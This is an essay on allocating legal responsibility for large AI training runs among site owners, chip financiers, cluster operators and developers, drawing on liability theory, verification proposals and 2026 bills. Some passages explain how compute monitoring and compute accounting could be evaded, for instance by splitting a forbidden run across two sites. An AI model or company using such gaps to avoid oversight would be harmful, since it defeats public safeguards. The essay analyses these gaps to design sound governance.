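Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) deals with companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Suppose the law makes the financing company pay for any theft, and the safeguard reduces the yearly chance of a $500 million theft from 3% to 1%, hence the expected saving of $10 million a year. The company's chips are pledged to lenders, and only $100 million would be left to pay anyone else. A theft therefore cannot cost it more than $100 million, and the safeguard saves it only 2% of that, or $2 million a year. It will not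 buy the safeguard for $4 million a year unless it has more than $200 million in free assets.

A negligence rule, under which a company that took proper care owes nothing, helps a little. Buying the safeguard then removes the whole 3% chance of having to pay, so the necessary assets fall to about $133 million. Compulsory insurance helps more if the insurer can check for the safeguard, because a policy covering the full $500 million should then cost $10 million a year less for a company that has it.

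| Company deciding whether to spend $4 million | What it saves | Does it buy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bears a quarter of the loss | $2.5 million | No |
| Bears a quarter, and the others pay $3 million of the cost | $2.5 million, for $1 million | Yes |
| Bears all of the loss | $10 million | Yes |
| Bears all of it, but a customer has promised to reimburse it | Nothing | No |
| Bears all of it, with $100 million of free assets | $2 million | No |
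| The same company with full compulsory insurance | $10 million in premiums | Yes, if the insurer checks |

Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) asked when the law should penalise a company for failing to stop somebody else's misconduct. A gatekeeper can prevent misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant can by refusing to sign false accounts. Kraakman thought this kind of liability would probably succeed only under four conditions:

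- Practicable penalties do not deter the wrongdoer.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to intervene.
- It can stop the misconduct reliably, whatever other options the wrongdoer has.
- The law can get it to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

The condition about other options is the hardest for a cluster to meet, because a developer that one company turns away can look for another company.

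### The site owner

A site owner is easy to find and cannot move its building. It often has permits before the chips arrive, when refusing an approval still costs the other companies fairly little. The owner can keep a tenant out or cut off its power, but it cannot supervise the tenant's work. Kraakman called gatekeepers of this type "bouncers".

A landlord that was legally responsible for the training run would therefore either sign whatever its tenant wrote or refuse AI tenants altogether. A narrower duty to check for a valid approval number before supplying power to a large AI hall would avoid this, and the carrier could do the same check before activating a fibre link. A tenant that obtained its approval with false information would still get power, but the tenant would be liable for that offence.

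Even so, it may be better to track chips than buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends this because secret data centres may be hard to detect, only a few companies make AI chips, and newer training methods let many data centres act as one. Its example of a site that could contribute to a large training run has 5,000 chips. The 120,000 chips in the running example would fill 24 such sites, and a regulator would not see any of the 24 landlords as important.

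Scher and Thiergart still want some monitoring of buildings, and the simplest method they describe needs the site owner's help. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. An authority could require site owners to allow this without making them apply for anything.

### The chip owner

Chip ownership is documented, so an authority could trace it by starting from the manufacturer's sales records and requiring every later owner to register. Much of the information already exists because owners' lenders want to know where their collateral is.

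An authority needs to know what chips are used for as well as where they are. Scher and Thiergart also propose "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of its chips' work and uses it to show that the chips' unexplained time is too short for a forbidden run. Over 90 days, the 60,000 chips at Site A provide about 130 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip available for one hour). At 34% of peak speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 82 million chip-hours. The registry would therefore have to account for at least 48 million chip-hours to rule out such a run.

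If Site B did the same separately, each site could leave nearly 82 million chip-hours unexplained, together enough for a joint run of 2 × 10^26 operations. An inspector would have to combine the two registries. The financing company could supply only the number of chips at Site A, and the operators would have to supply the rest of the information.

Scher and Thiergart assign the registry to "data centers" without saying which company inside a data center should keep it. This matters little for their main purpose, since one government checking another may not care which company keeps the records. A domestic law would need to specify the company to avoid repeating the confusion over who "possesses" a cluster in the 2023 US order.

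A treaty can postpone choosing the responsible party. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Any concentration of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility.

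This limit applies to where chips are located, regardless of who owns them, so a financing company could presumably keep its title if the chips were in a monitored facility. Nobody could get approval for the two-site run, because Site A alone would pass 10^24 operations in about 14 hours. For smaller runs, each government would still have to decide which company should apply for approval. Sixteen H100s could pass 10^22 operations in about three weeks, so some of those runs could happen outside monitored facilities, where the developer might be the only company that knew approval was needed.

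The chip owner's lack of money is a stronger objection to making it legally responsible for the training run than to making it register the chips, because a company with few free assets can still report accurately what it bought and where it sent it. The law could require the owner to hold more capital or buy insurance, and the cost might be modest compared with the price of the chips. But the insurer would have to inspect machines that its customer does not operate, and it would have few past thefts of AI models on which to base a premium.

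### The cluster operator

Heim and colleagues make the most detailed case for involving the cluster operator, which they call a compute provider. They would give it four jobs:

- protecting models and equipment
- keeping records of customers' computing use
- verifying who customers are and some of what they do
- restricting access for those that break the rules

Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, as do banks when they look for money laundering.

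The proposal is meant to complement rules for developers, not replace them. If developers needed a licence, an operator could refuse to rent chips to unlicensed ones. The operator would then help enforce the licensing rule without being responsible for the model.

The operator is what Kraakman calls a "chaperone", a gatekeeper that deals with its customer throughout the activity and can notice changes. It can usually recognise large-scale training from data it already collects. But a developer it turns away might go to another operator or another country. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on several countries adopting it. The problem is smaller within one country, since few operators can offer tens of thousands of chips at short notice.

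Heim and colleagues focus on companies that "own and operate" data centres, but no company does both at Site A. Most of their argument depends on access to the machines and the customer's account, so it still applies to the cluster operator there. The operator would have to share the security work with the landlord, though, and the authority would lose the reassurance that the company answering for a breach owns a valuable building and equipment. The authority could require the operator to carry insurance. This would work better than requiring the chip owner to do so, because the insurer could inspect what the operator actually runs.

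An operator also sees only half of a two-site run. For a site that is not supposed to take part in such a run, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves, but their outside link is only fast enough to carry a chatbot's answers. An operator that accepted this limit could certify that its chips were not part of a larger run without reading the customer's code.

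The limit on bandwidth between sites would have to be very low, because Google's calculations suggest that two sites could train a small model together over a link of only 0.1 gigabits a second. The limit also wouldn't help at Sites A and B, where the companies want to train jointly. There, the developer would have to tell each operator about the other site and have both operators confirm it.

When the same company is both operator and developer, as Meta is at Hyperion, no independent party checks the customer. Heim and colleagues would also apply the duties to a company's internal use, so the company could not avoid them by claiming to have no customer. But the company would still be supervising itself, so the authority would have to send its own inspectors.

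The opposite problem arises when the operator competes with its customer, as SpaceX does with Anthropic. A duty to verify would give the operator a legal reason to ask about its rival's plans. The law could avoid most of this problem by requiring the developer to send sensitive details to the authority and give the operator only an approval number and the permitted amount of computing. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, because the duties would cover only the largest providers and jobs.

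### The developer

Calabresi and Hirschoff's test favours making the developer responsible for the most serious harms, because the developer knows the purpose of the run and can decide not to start it. The developer also still controls the model after the run, when the operators may have moved on to other customers.

Most recent proposals also make the developer responsible. No bill introduced in 2026 appears to license clusters themselves, though the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Sanders and Casar probably comes closest. It would require companies to get government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill's temporary pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. It would therefore include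 the two-site run.

Both versions of the bill are in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in January, unless their sponsors reintroduce them. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, but Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, was unsure whether the party's moderates would support it.

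Wilkins also reports that AI companies would have to give the new department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. A developer that rents its chips cannot promise access to another company's data centre. Congress could authorise training runs only at sites whose operators had already agreed to inspections, which would give operators that wanted developers' business a reason to agree.

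The bill's penalties could affect companies that made no decisions about the training run. Tom's Guide reports that the government could seize assets associated with a violation. If those assets included leased chips, the financing company could lose nearly everything it owned because of a run it could not see or stop. A clause protecting owners that did not know about the violation would prevent this, but it would also give owners a reason not to ask how their chips were being used.

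Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a different way of regulating developers. Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation based on five principles:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators embedded in companies
- a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves
- limits on the pace of development at the frontier

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes proposed laws that would apply only to companies at the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model, and regulators could block training that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies don't seem to need regulators' approval first, so a run could begin if regulators did nothing.

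This goes further than Amodei's earlier position. As he wrote in a previous essay, Anthropic at first concluded that the law should require developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and critical incidents.

He also prefers thresholds based on a model's capabilities over thresholds based on computing power. A capability threshold would help with shared clusters, because companies could not avoid it by splitting a run between two sites. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it, while operators can count their chips on the first day. An authority that wanted to act before a run began would probably still need a computing threshold to decide which runs to examine.

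OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes the proposal as a system of tiers in which a company would have to show that it was protected against the next tier's risks before moving up. OpenAI's leaders did not explain the government's role or the consequences for a company that broke the rules. The plan therefore requires companies to produce the evidence but does not say who should approve it.

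Critics doubt that anyone can hold developers to such duties. Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company could confirm either date. This is a good reason not to rely on the developer's word, but a weaker reason not to make the developer responsible. Where Anthropic rents chips that another company runs, the operator would notice tens of thousands of them starting to work together. Requiring operators to report the start of a large job would give the authority a second source, though this would help much less where the developer ran its own machines.

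Competition is another reason for doubt, because a company that waits while its competitors continue may lose customers and staff. Rodriguez notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI said in 2025 it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is mainly an argument against voluntary promises. If every developer needed the same approval, none would fall behind by waiting for it, except relative to developers in countries without such a law. An export control or a duty on operators could reach some of those developers.

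Developers could also treat the paperwork as a formality. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that a company could game its risk reports, and complains that Anthropic has written one safety document for California's law and another for its own use. Embedded evaluators can partly remedy this by comparing a report with what staff do, but thezvi thinks companies have not yet given them all the access promised. A law could specify that access, but evaluators at the developer's office would still need separate permission to enter Sites A and B.

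Amodei wants regulation to leave ordinary liability in place, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault" (thezvi quotes the passage with approval). Liability alone would not be enough, even for a very rich developer. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public, according to UA.News, but a pandemic started with an AI model's help could cost many times that. Shavell's point about companies that cannot pay therefore applies to Anthropic as well as to a financing company, which is a reason to examine the most dangerous training runs before they start.

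### A lead applicant with joint liability

An authority could let the companies choose which of them applies for approval, while holding all of them jointly and severally liable. The authority would then have one file and one contact. The companies probably know better than a legislator which of them can manage the others, and joint liability would give each a reason to reject a careless partner.

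Joint liability also deals with partners that cannot pay. If carelessness at Site B led to the $500 million theft and the second operator had only $50 million, the developer could have to cover the other $450 million. The developer would therefore probably insist on better security at Site B or on insurance before signing.

But joint liability does not solve Holmström's problem, because the authority collects the loss once and the partners then divide it. If the four companies divide it equally, the $4 million safeguard still saves each of them only $2.5 million. If one company is insolvent, each of the others saves $3.3 million, which is still too little. If two are insolvent, each of the remaining two saves $5 million, which is enough for either to buy the safeguard alone.

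Dividing the final cost by fault would restore the incentive to buy safeguards, because the company that should have bought the missing one would expect to bear the whole loss. A court would need to identify that company. The authority could help by requiring the lead applicant to list each safeguard in the application, with the name and signature of the company that must provide it.

Joint liability could also lead a large developer to refuse to work with a small operator, however careful, because the operator could not pay its share after a theft. A company that owned and ran both sites would need no partner, so the law might favour the biggest cloud companies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn more generally against creating regulatory machinery that could concentrate power in a few companies. Fist was also a main author of the proposal to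 use cloud companies as intermediaries.

A cap on what each partner can owe for another's fault would make small companies more acceptable as partners, but it could leave some of the public's losses unpaid. With a cap of $100 million, the developer, the operator at Site A and the financing company could together owe $300 million for the theft at Site B. The Site B operator's $50 million would bring the total to $350 million, leaving $150 million unpaid.

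### Separate certificates for each layer

Under a layered system, as with English environmental permits, each company would be responsible only for what it controls. At Site A, the site owner would be responsible for the building, each operator for its machines and their security, and the developer for the training run. The financing company might only have to register its chips. A site owner could get a building certified before it had a tenant.

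The system would also save work when developers change. Suppose ten developers use Sites A and B in turn, for one run each. If the authority examined all four companies' parts for every run, it would carry out 40 reviews. If the certificates for the building and the two operators stayed valid throughout, it would need 13 reviews, three for those certificates and ten for the developers.

Gaps between the certificates are the main danger. At Grenfell Tower, each firm assumed that another was dealing with fire safety, and three valid certificates for Sites A and B could similarly leave nobody responsible for the link between the sites. The authority could require the developer's certificate to cover the link and the plan for stopping both sites, and to name the other certificates it relies on. The developer's certificate would then be an approval for the whole cluster in most respects, except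 that the second operator, not the developer, would answer for a false statement about the locks at Site B.

A certificate can also go out of date during a run, for example if the second operator replaces its security contractor. The operator could have a duty to tell the developer and the authority about such changes. The authority could then suspend that site's certificate, and the developer would have to stop using the site even if the rest of the run continued.

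If private auditors issued the certificates, companies might look for the most lenient auditor. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed rating independent evaluators and having a system assign them to developers. The same approach could work for operators and site owners. It might work better for checking their sites than for judging whether a model is safe, because auditors can check locks and access records fairly consistently.

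Certificates could also come in grades. Anthropic now requires its staff to use clusters with tightly restricted access when they train or run its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, also wants regulators to be able to block training when a model reaches a given level of capability without matching security. If grades were public, an operator could earn a high grade before it had a customer, and a developer would know which sites it could use.

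However, a model might become more capable than its developer expected and need a higher grade partway through the run. If only Site A had that grade, the developer would have to stop using Site B until its operator improved security there. The companies would need to agree in advance on who would pay for the idle chips, because otherwise the developer would have a financial reason to delay testing the model until the run was over.
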